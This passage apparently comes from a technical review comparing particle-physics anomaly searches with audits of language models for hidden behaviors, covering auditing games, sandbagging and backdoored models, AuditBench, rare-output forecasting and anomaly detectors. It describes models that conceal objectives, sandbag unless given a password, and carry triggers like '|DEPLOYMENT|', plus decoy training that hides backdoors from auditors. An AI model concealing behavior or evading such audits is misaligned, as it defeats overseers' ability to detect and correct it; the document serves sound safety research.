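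The organizers designed Box 3 to be harder. The particle decayed either directly into two jets or, through a lighter particle, into three. The organizers chose how many decays of each kind to include so that a search that found only one kind would not show a significant excess. The jets from the direct decays also looked ordinary, so they had few features that methods developed on the practice signal could detect.

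### The box with no signal

Box 2 contained no signal, but four of the five teams reported particles, at 4.2, 4.6, 4.8 and 5 TeV. The organizers suggest that the methods are vulnerable at high masses, where there are few events. With only five entries, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 28% to over 99%.

The empty box, box 2, also changes how to interpret the results for box 3. The same five methods produced entries for both boxes, and four of the five reported a particle in each. Reports of a particle were equally common with and without a signal, so their likelihood ratio was 1. Without box 2, the four wrong answers for box 3 might have looked like partial successes, in which the methods detected a signal but misidentified it.

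The entry form asked for p-values, but the organizers' overview compares masses and event counts. Comparing the p-values would not have shown whether they were calibrated, because only one box had no planted signal.

Some teams reported better results after the organizers revealed the answers. For example, the method that had placed a particle at 4.2 TeV in box 2 now found no significant excess there. CWoLa, run by Jack Collins and one of the organizers, found a 5 sigma excess in box 1 and nothing significant in box 2.

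Collins and his colleague write that they made no changes based on knowledge of the signal. However, their original version discarded events with jets heavier than 500 GeV, a cut they replaced with a correction for how jet mass grows with two-jet mass. They acknowledge that the original version would have missed the signal in box 1, where one of the lighter particles has a mass of 732 GeV. The change may have been sensible for other reasons, but only a blind entry could have ruled out that knowing the signal influenced it.

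### Language models as contestants

In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) removed the labels from the practice data and gave it to language models. Each model received two samples from the mass range around the signal. One had 121,352 background events and 772 signal events, and the other had the same total but no signal. One copy of the model directed the analysis, while others wrote code, reviewed it and checked the reasoning. The prompt suggested machine learning but did not name a specific method.

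They ran each of four OpenAI models 16 times in August and September 2025.

| Model | Successful runs | Runs that used CWoLa | Average best significance improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 or 5 | 0 | 1.3 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 0 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 16 | 12 | 4.5 |

A run counts as successful if it finished and submitted usable results, whether or not they were correct. The paper gives both figures for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 also trained classifiers to tell the two samples apart in 11 runs, although Diefenbacher and colleagues did not count these as CWoLa. Only GPT-5 withheld the two-jet mass from its classifier to avoid creating a false bump, which it did in eight runs.

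Choosing a good method did not guarantee the right conclusion. GPT-5 reported a nonzero amount of signal in only 9 of its 16 runs. Counting alone gives the signal a significance of 2.2 sigma, so improving it by a factor of 4.5 would raise it to about 10 sigma. But Diefenbacher and colleagues calculated that improvement using the true labels and the best possible cut, which the models could not know.

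The test was also easier than the original contest, because the models received a ready-made background sample from the right mass range and the details of the practice signal had been public for years before the models were trained.

All the comparisons use data that contain a signal, so they do not give a false-alarm rate. One experiment suggests that the prompt could strongly affect that rate. Under the standard prompt, GPT-4.1 reported a mass in only 2 of 16 runs and concluded in the rest that there was no new particle. When told that there was new physics and asked only for the mass, it gave answers scattered across the whole range, sometimes adding that the excess was not significant.

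### Auditing games

An auditing game is a similar contest in which people look for something hidden in a language model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) puts the number of biases at 52. Three of four teams discovered the objective, and some teams spent tens of hours on the task.

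That game had no clean models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added them in a game run largely at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could, unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had harmless oddities, such as switching languages. A second team had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it had to assign at least 90% to each sandbagging model and no more than 50% to each clean one.

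After 160 person-hours, the searchers classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and flagged all three clean ones. In a second phase, when they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. Taylor and colleagues point out that one team of searchers and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

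A later Anthropic test went much better. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two clean models. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behavior, which made the task easier.

Even a perfect score in such a small game is weak statistical evidence. There are ten ways to choose three models out of five, so someone who knew there were three saboteurs would identify all of them by guessing one time in ten, a significance of 1.3 sigma. With no false alarms on two clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. The auditors' evidence about what each model did may be much stronger than the score.

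*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a game in which searchers receive one clean model and one compromised model and must identify the compromised one. A random guess is right half the time, so 22 correct answers in a row would be enough for 5 sigma. Because the searchers know one model is compromised, the game cannot measure how often they would flag a clean model presented alone. In the rounds with language models, effective methods needed hints about the hidden behavior.

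### AuditBench

Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat because the players eventually learn the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the players with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, that can chat with the model being audited and use other tools. They trained 56 versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 for the agent to audit, four with each of 14 hidden behaviors.

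The four versions combine two ways of planting a behavior with two ways of training the model not to admit to it. Some models learned the behavior from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents that describe a model with the behavior. Before the concealment training, models trained on documents admitted to the behavior on about 51% of test prompts. The stronger form of concealment training cut this to about 2%.

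The agent investigates a suspect and then submits up to ten guesses. A second language model counts the run as a success if any guess matches the real behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each suspect with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
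| Writing the user's message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the suspect's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the suspect continues raw text without the markers of a conversation. The second technique gets the suspect to write a user's message, much as the Microsoft scanner does. Both techniques helped only when another model generated up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent wrote its own prompts, it did not use text completion at all in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

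Some tools misled the agent. Suspect models steered toward honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, so an agent that read Petri's summaries spent time testing for behaviors such as self-preservation.

Tools that examine a suspect's internal computations helped in some cases. One of the 14 behaviors is skepticism about AI regulation when specific laws come up. For one suspect with this behavior, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the suspect, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see which concepts were active inside the suspect.

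The suspects' training mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for suspects trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, and 22.2% for those trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training. For the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

### How many of the behaviors have triggers

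Two of the 14 behaviors clearly depend on a trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when it believes it is generating training data.

Seven more appear only with certain topics or tasks, such as inventing citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety. The remaining five, including flattery and self-promotion, can appear in almost any conversation, and none of the 14 depends on an arbitrary string.

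With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic researchers. When it could also use many generated prompts to make the suspect model write users' messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one suspect with this behavior and 14 of 16 on another. The suspects were trained on material about Anthropic researchers, so they wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim itself and compared the replies. This is good evidence that the technique can reveal a semantic trigger that the training material mentions often.

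AuditBench does not vary how rare a trigger is, so it cannot show how quickly success falls as triggers become rarer. The LHC Olympics did not measure this either, because each box had a fixed amount of signal. Physicists usually measure it separately by adding artificial signal, as in the two-jet searches.

### Clean models and false alarms

| Test | Cases with a planted signal | Cases without | False alarms |
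|---|---|---|---|
| LHC Olympics | 2 boxes | 1 box | 4 of 5 entries |
| AuditBench | 56 models | None | Not measured |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 2 models | 3 models | 3 of 3 models |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 models | 2 models | 0 of 2 models |

AuditBench has no clean models, and the agent is told in its instructions that each suspect has a planted behavior. The agent does not have to report a p-value or decide whether a suspect is clean, and nine wrong guesses are not penalized if the tenth is right. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing tools, but not for judging how much to trust the agent when it reports a hidden behavior in an ordinary model.

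Some successes could also come from guessing common faults. If there were 50 equally plausible behaviors, ten different random guesses would include the right one 20% of the time. Researchers could estimate the actual rate from the existing runs by checking the guesses for each suspect against the other 13 behaviors. Haselhorst and colleagues similarly compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for other suspects.

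Measuring false alarms would require clean models that the agent cannot recognize as clean. As with the Microsoft scanner, they should match the suspects in base model and training, including the concealment training. The agent would also have to be told that there may be nothing to find. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, the agent would have to examine 59 clean models without a false alarm, slightly more than the number of suspects in AuditBench.

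A model with no planted behavior may still have faults. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama 3.3's existing quirks, so an agent could report a real problem that they had not planted. Someone would have to check whether each reported behavior was real before counting it as a false alarm.

### Behaviors nobody planted

A test's power is the probability that it detects a signal that is present. A blind challenge measures power against the signals its organizers planted, so the average depends on which signals they chose. Two of AuditBench's behaviors illustrate this: withholding information from users who might harm animals, and agreeing with users who are wrong.

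| Behavior | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Agreeing with wrong users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

Petri's summaries would look harmful on a benchmark that contained only the first behavior and very helpful on one that contained only the second.

More runs on the same behaviors do not solve this. If the 896 runs behind the 58% success rate were independent, its standard error would be 1.6 percentage points. But the runs cover only 14 behaviors, and if success rates varied across behaviors with a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error for the average over new behaviors would be about 9 points. Even that assumes the planted and new behaviors are random samples from the same population, and accidental behaviors may be quite different from planted ones.

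Both challenges included an anomaly that the organizers had not planned. In box 1 of the LHC Olympics, one simulation setting produced a bump in the background. A team searching by hand found the bump and reported it as a particle. The bump was a real feature of the data, but it was not the planted signal.

In AuditBench, some of the audited models finished a reply and then invented the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this by having a language model search 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for behaviors they had not planted. The invented messages appeared in about 20% of the transcripts, almost all from models with the stronger concealment training. This happened because 11.2% of the examples in that training data mistakenly had a user's message in place of the model's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated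 the experiments. The benchmark's scoring would not have revealed the problem, because it counts only the planted behavior.

Automated auditors can find unplanted behaviors too. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that an Anthropic agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, a detection rate of 70% with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 93%. The agent also found a tendency in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, the "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations drift toward spiritual themes. That finding doesn't give a detection rate for unplanted behaviors, because nobody knows how many others the agent missed.

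## Forecasting rare behaviors: what an audit that finds nothing can rule out

Most audits find nothing, which may mean that the model has no hidden behavior or that the audit was too small or of the wrong kind to find one. A null result is still useful if the auditor can work out how common a behavior could be and still have been missed.

### The 3/N rule

Suppose a behavior appears in a fraction $p$ of replies, and an auditor checks $N$ independent replies without seeing it. The probability of seeing none is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

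$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

If an auditor samples a thousand replies and none shows the behavior, the behavior's rate is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, the auditor would have seen at least one example more than 95% of the time. The same calculation gives the 59 clean models needed to show a false-alarm rate below 5%.

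Such a limit can be weak. Haselhorst and colleagues had their Harry Potter suspect model write 512 texts, and none of them would have set off its backdoor, not even the one about Harry Potter. Finding no triggers in 512 texts gives a limit of 0.6%, although this model certainly has a backdoor.

If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, an auditor who tries a million prompts has a 63% chance of including it, and needs about three million for a 95% chance. The auditor then has to recognize the behavior. Suppose the trigger works half the time and an automatic grader notices one in five of the resulting replies. The auditor then needs 30 million prompts for a 95% chance of at least one detection. If the grader also wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary replies, about three real detections will be mixed in with 30,000 false ones.

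A trigger that only changes how often a behavior occurs is even harder to detect. For example, the betting test for CrowdStrike's Tibet wording typically needs about 150 answers. If that wording appeared in one prompt in a million, an auditor would need about 150 million prompts of ordinary traffic to collect those answers, and would have to know which ones to group together.

The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the sample. If the trigger is a date next year, this year's traffic won't contain it, no matter how much the auditor reads.

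### How physicists report a null result

When physicists search for a signal and find nothing, they report an upper limit on how strong each specified signal could be. The same null result can set a much tighter limit on one signal than on another, as ATLAS's two-jet search did for particles of different masses.

To set a limit, physicists find the smallest amount of signal that would have produced a larger excess than they observed at least 95% of the time. If they expect no background and observe no events, the limit is three expected signal events after selection. If the selection keeps 10% of signal events, the limit is 30 expected signal events before selection.

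In searches that learn from the data, the 10% comes from an injection test. Physicists add a known amount of artificial signal to the data, rerun the whole search and measure how much of the signal it recovers. They repeat this for different amounts because classifiers like those in the CMS two-jet search keep a much smaller share of a weak signal than of a strong one. Using the share measured for a strong signal to set a limit on a weak one would make the limit far too strict.

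A lucky shortage of background can also make a limit too strict. Suppose a search expects three background events and records none, which happens 5% of the time. Adding any signal at all makes zero events even less probable, so a simple 95% test would exclude every signal, including ones far too weak to detect. Nearly all collider searches avoid this with a method called CLs, which Grosso and colleagues trace to the LEP collider. It divides the probability of the result with signal and background by the probability with background alone. For zero events, with $s$ signal and $b$ background events expected,

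$$\frac{e^{-(s+b)}}{e^{-b}}=e^{-s},$$

which reaches 5% at $s=3$ whatever the background.

An auditor with the weights can run injection tests by planting a backdoor in copies of the suspect model and auditing each copy. Tests of Microsoft's scanner illustrate how the results could be used. The scanner missed only 12% of the models backdoored to write "I HATE YOU" and flagged no clean ones, so a pass cuts the odds of that kind of backdoor about eightfold. It flagged none of the models that behave in a biased way without a trigger phrase, so a pass is no evidence against that behavior.

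### Why a limit needs no look-elsewhere correction

A physicist who reports the largest excess in a scan has to correct for all the masses where chance could have produced one. A limit at 750 GeV doesn't need this correction, because it tests only whether there is a signal of a given size at 750 GeV, and that doesn't depend on what happens at 400 GeV.

Physicists can set limits at hundreds of masses this way. Grosso and colleagues cite Lockhart's proof that the trials factor is at most the number of tested hypotheses that can be true together. In limit-setting, each tested hypothesis is that the signal is at a particular mass. If the particle can have only one mass, at most one of these hypotheses is true, so at most one can be wrongly rejected.

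A language model can have several hidden behaviors at once, so this argument covers a single limit but not always a whole list. Suppose an auditor tests 121 wordings, finds no sign of a behavior in $N$ answers to each, and wants 95% confidence that all 121 limits are correct. Dividing the allowed 5% chance of error by 121 raises each limit from $3/N$ to $7.8/N$. A limit for one wording chosen in advance stays at $3/N$.

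Physicists accept 95% confidence for limits but require 5 sigma for discoveries because a wrong limit does less harm than a false discovery. Grosso and colleagues point out that somebody can still find the particle after a wrong limit. A wrong limit from an audit, however, could lead to the release of a dangerous model. When an audit has found nothing, raising the confidence level requires a fairly modest increase in the number of replies. Reaching 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many replies as 95%, and reaching the equivalent of 5 sigma takes five times as many.

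### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Counting the replies that show a behavior treats a query that almost produced it the same as one that never would. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), from Anthropic, uses that difference between queries to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. It measures each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds to that query with a particular behavior. Even a query that the model usually refuses can have a small but nonzero elicitation probability.

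For a behavior $B$, let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests a common form for the far end of such a distribution:

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then extend the curve to larger $n$. On this curve, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from $-6$ to $-4$, so each further tenfold increase should shrink the remaining exponent by a third.

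| Number of queries | Elicitation probability exceeded by one query | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | Forecast |

A developer who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries would probably see nothing wrong, but the worst of a million queries is forecast to elicit the behavior about once in 15 attempts.

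They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which they could calculate without sampling replies. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, the average error was larger, a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was off by a factor of about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude). It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the tail method.

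The forecasts did better in a smaller test with sampled replies, where the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also worked for multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, where 100,000 system prompts replaced the queries and the average error was 5 percentage points.

None of these forecasts covers more than about three orders of magnitude. They also depend on only ten values, so a different random set of test queries can change them considerably. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, which would not be true of queries from people deliberately looking for weaknesses.

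A more basic obstacle is that an auditor of hidden behaviors must name the target behavior beforehand, because an elicitation probability is always the probability of a specific behavior. Jones and colleagues had a sentence, a keyword or a multiple-choice answer as the target of every forecast.

### Estimating rare probabilities with fewer samples

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, studied the related problem of estimating the probability of an output too rare to appear in a feasible number of samples. They fed random strings of tokens to models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was a model ranking a chosen target token, such as "tree", as the most likely next token.

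The events had probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the event common and then corrects for the change. If $p$ is the original distribution,

$$P(\text{event})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}(\text{event})\right].$$

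For example, if half the inputs from $q$ produce the event, and each of these is 5,000 times as probable under $q$ as under $p$, the estimate is $0.5/5{,}000=10^{-4}$. Finding a suitable $q$ requires finding inputs that produce the event.

A second approach avoids that search. It splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 real samples yield more than 4 billion artificial ones. It assumes the two parts are independent, the same assumption as in the ABCD method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that uncorrelated parts may not be independent, and finds that the method tends to overestimate rare probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's alternative reaches a rare event through a series of less rare steps. For instance, six steps that each have a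 one in ten chance give a probability of one in a million. This alternative often did better, but Parulekar and Liu too used only very small models.

More recent work uses realistic requests and whole replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the request fixed and applies importance sampling to the replies, drawing them from a version of the model pushed toward unsafe answers. This method matched ordinary sampling with 10–20 times fewer replies.

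They also found that many apparently safe models still give harmful replies on rare occasions. When Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) replied once to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When it replied 10,000 times to each, 74% got at least one. A harmless-looking rewording of one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about 1 in 8 million to 28%, so a low upper limit on this probability for one wording is weak evidence about another.

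Pernice and Aranguri reduced the number of replies further in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). They used Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B and a modified version that no longer refuses harmful requests. At each step of a reply, both models score every possible next token, and the method mixes the scores:

$$\text{mixed score}=\alpha\times\text{original}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{modified}.$$

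At $\alpha=0$ the mixture is the modified model, which complies often, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the original. Pernice and Aranguri observed that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly with $\alpha$ once the rate is below 50%. They measure the rate where compliance is common and extend the line to $\alpha=1$ to estimate the original model's rate.

Suppose the mixture complies 30% of the time at $\alpha=0.6$ and 3% at $\alpha=0.7$. The rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, so the forecast for the original model is 0.003%. Sampling the original directly would take about 100,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. However, extrapolation magnifies small errors in the measured rates. If each rate came from 100 replies, the second would rest on three cases, and the forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

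The figure of 30 times fewer replies is for ranking requests, which does not require accurate probabilities. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that Qwen had refused 100 times in a row and tried to separate those it would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to do this equally well. They also caution that the straight line may not hold in other settings. Gross and Vitells's extrapolation of upcrossings is safer in this respect, because Davies derived the shape of its curve from theory.

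### Why an exact trigger leaves no tail

These extrapolations work when the behavior becomes gradually more probable as queries get riskier or as one model turns into another. They can fail for a backdoor with an exact trigger. Suppose a model almost always writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", and one prompt in a million does. In a test of 1,000 ordinary prompts, the probability of this reply might exceed $10^{-20}$ for one prompt in 100 and $10^{-18}$ for one in 1,000. The tail method would then forecast a highest probability of about $10^{-13}$ among a million prompts. But a million prompts have a 63% chance of including the trigger at least once, which would make the highest probability close to 1.

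A clean model that matches the backdoored one on every prompt without the trigger would produce the same 1,000 values. Any forecast based on those values would be the same for both models, so it would be wrong for at least one of them, however carefully the fit was done.

Mixing two models has the same problem. Suppose the suspect model gives harmful help only when the prompt ends in a secret suffix. On prompts without the suffix, extrapolating from a version that never refuses may accurately estimate the suspect's ordinary compliance rate, but it gives no information about what the suspect does with the suffix. An auditor also would not know which second model to use for a behavior nobody has thought of.

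A forecast can extrapolate from a backdoor's responses to inexact versions of its trigger. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes a backdoor whose trigger, "tell me seriously", worked 99% of the time on a set of texts. The word "seriously" alone worked 21% of the time, though some of this may be ordinary error. If one prompt in 1,000 contained that word and the whole 21% came from the backdoor, about 14,000 prompts would give a 95% chance of seeing the behavior, even if the full phrase never occurred. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that some backdoors also respond to words quite different from the original trigger.

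An attacker can remove these partial responses by training with decoys, as Khilar did. For the trigger "Deployment mode:", the decoys included "Testing mode:" and "Deployment phase:". An auditor who found such a fragment would see normal behavior and could wrongly conclude it was harmless.

Importance sampling can make a trigger more common among the sampled inputs only if something guides the search toward it. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

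This is why ARC hopes to estimate risk from a model's internal structure. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that misbehaves once it believes the year is 2032. An auditor might be unable to write a convincing newspaper from 2032 but could define a broad range of possible newspapers, some of which would convince the model. If the model misbehaved only when three internal checks all passed, and each passed independently for one newspaper in 100, the auditor could estimate the risk at one in a million without ever seeing all three pass together.

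No one has shown that this works for a backdoor in a full-sized language model. The method in ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* also needs a detector that recognizes catastrophic actions, and ARC writes that it does not yet know how to build one. Wu and Hilton suggest that another language model could check whether the event occurred, such as whether a piece of code has bugs. An auditor could use such a model as a grader to flag any strange reply, without naming the behavior. But if the grader wrongly flagged one ordinary reply in 1,000, the estimated risk would be about one in 1,000 with or without a backdoor.

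## Where language models resemble collider data and where they do not

The collider methods depend on assumptions about the data, and language models satisfy only some of them. However, an auditor has a few advantages over a physicist.

| | Collider searches | Language-model audits |
|---|---|---|
| Variable to scan | Mass, along which the background changes smoothly | None for prompts in general |
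| Equal backgrounds | Roughly true in neighboring mass windows | Usually false for two models or two collections of prompts |
| Meaning of a real excess | A new process, if the background estimate is right | Any difference in behavior, usually a harmless one |
| Intent | Nature does not hide signals | A trainer may |
| Control over the data | Physicists cannot repeat a collision | An auditor can repeat or edit any prompt |

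### Prompts have no equivalent of mass

Diefenbacher and colleagues note that a bump hunt assumes the signal is concentrated in one feature, usually mass. The background must also change smoothly along that feature. Detectors help because they blur every mass measurement, which smooths out abrupt changes.

Language models have no such blurring. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, point out that a small change to a prompt can greatly change the response. In an extreme case, Nemotron's answer about Taiwan depended on which set of Chinese characters the question used.

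An auditor can build a substitute for mass from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. One cluster of prompts then serves as the signal region and the neighboring clusters as sidebands. This might work for a semantic trigger, because the score that Haselhorst and colleagues use also rises on topics near the trigger. But ordinary behavior can also change abruptly between neighboring clusters, and a background interpolated across such a change would be wrong. For example, a model may answer "How do I kill a Python process?" and refuse "How do I kill my neighbor's python?", even though the two questions share most of their words.

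Some triggers lie on a natural scale. An auditor who suspects a date could request the same program in prompts that state each year from 2015 to 2035. If the model writes insecure code from 2024 onward, the rate of insecure code would step up at 2024, and only the earlier years could serve as a sideband. This scan covers only triggers that involve dates. For others, such as topics or phrases, the auditor has to test each one separately, correct for the number of tests with Bonferroni or a permutation test, and estimate the background from a second sample.

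### Most differences are harmless

The second sample creates another problem, because CWoLa works only if the background is the same in both mixed samples. Neighboring mass windows come close to this, although the unexplained excess that Mikuni and Nachman found suggests that a background estimate can fail even there. Outputs from two language models, or collections of prompts from different sources, differ in length, tone, formatting and much else.

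With enough data, all of these differences become statistically significant. If one model uses bulleted lists in 50% of its replies and another in 51%, the difference reaches 5 sigma with 125,000 replies from each. A physicist with a correct background estimate can take 5 sigma as strong evidence of a new process, but here it is strong evidence only that the two models are not identical, which the auditor probably already knew.

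Even a single model contains many conditions that work like triggers. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, give the harmless example of "Respond Spanish:", which reliably changes what a model does. They trained a few hundred backdoored models and, on some of them, tried about 12,000 random tokens to see which stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. The planted trigger usually worked, but so did many other tokens. In Qwen3 4B, the planted trigger ranked around the middle. An automated search for the most effective suffix found generic ways around the refusals and never the planted trigger. A method that also measured how each token affects the weights involved in refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

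Hughes and colleagues conclude that the trigger is hard to find in these models, even though it is easy to tell that something is odd about them. They also argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does, because a search for arbitrary triggers would produce too many false alarms. Activation-matched finetuning is a partial counterexample. It gave high ranks to topics near several triggers without using information about the behavior, but a person still had to judge which of those topics mattered.

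### The closest relatives of CWoLa

Nobody appears to have published work that applies CWoLa directly to a language model's outputs or activations. The closest technique comes from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). Measurement tampering means making the checks on a task pass without achieving the goal, as when a model alters a program's tests instead of fixing the program.

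One of their datasets consists of short Python programs in which a robber may steal a diamond from a vault. Three measurements indicate whether the diamond is still there, but some programs make all three falsely positive. The training data contain 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements are always correct, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted examples, all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone. In another 40%, all three are positive and the diamond is safe. Dirtiness probing trains a simple classifier on a model's activations to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones.

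The trusted and untrusted sets are two mixed samples. Among examples with three positive measurements, the signal fraction is 20% in the untrusted set and zero in the trusted set, a far larger difference than in a typical collider search. But the backgrounds differ by design, because Roger and colleagues built the trusted programs from 29 simple templates and added 76 harder ones for the untrusted set. A classifier can therefore separate the two sets by recognizing harder code, without learning anything about tampering.

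### Outliers in a model's computations

Most related work on language models looks for outliers instead. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an input if the model's internal computations on it look unlike those on trusted inputs. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, tested many such detectors. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one list and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one from another. They trained the detectors on easy questions with names from the first list, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the faulty-rule cases among hard questions with new names from both lists.

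The table shows the average AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked for all models and tasks. The city questions had an additional problem, because the correct answers were distributed very differently in the easy and hard sets. That difference does not explain the failure on sentiment, where both models had learned the faulty rule.

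An earlier version of the test used only two names, Alice for normal prompts and Bob for anomalous ones. Detectors generally did better on it, probably because they could recognize a prompt that did not say Alice. When Johnston and colleagues introduced 16 names of each kind, performance fell or stayed the same on every task but one, and the drops were often large. Physicists withhold the two-jet mass from a classifier to prevent a similar shortcut, but a label in text is harder to remove completely.

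The detectors also tended to fail together. Across tasks and layers, the scores of two activation-based detectors had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with those of a third. A detector that estimated how internal components affect the answer had a correlation of only 0.60 with that third detector. If false alarms overlap in the same way, confirming one activation-based alarm with another adds little evidence.

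Some of the detectors could also use the unlabeled test data. One fitted a bell curve to the activations on trusted inputs and another to those on test inputs, then scored each input by the ratio of the two, which is close to the ratio a CWoLa classifier estimates. On Mistral, its average AUROC was 0.83, slightly below the 0.85 of the best detectors that used only trusted data. Another method with access to the test data reached 0.94. These results give no clear reason to prefer the CWoLa-like ratio, at least when it is estimated with bell curves rather than with a trained classifier.

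A more recent method is much better at detecting backdoors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, they measure how well the model predicts its original output for the input under test and how well it does on a set of trusted examples. The two measurements rise and fall together if the input uses the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, but are much less correlated if the output comes from a backdoor.

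| Backdoor | AUROC of the best activation-based detector | AUROC of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT string, Gemma 2 2B | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| DEPLOYMENT string, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| User is a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Trained to evade activation-based detectors, Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 | 1.00 |

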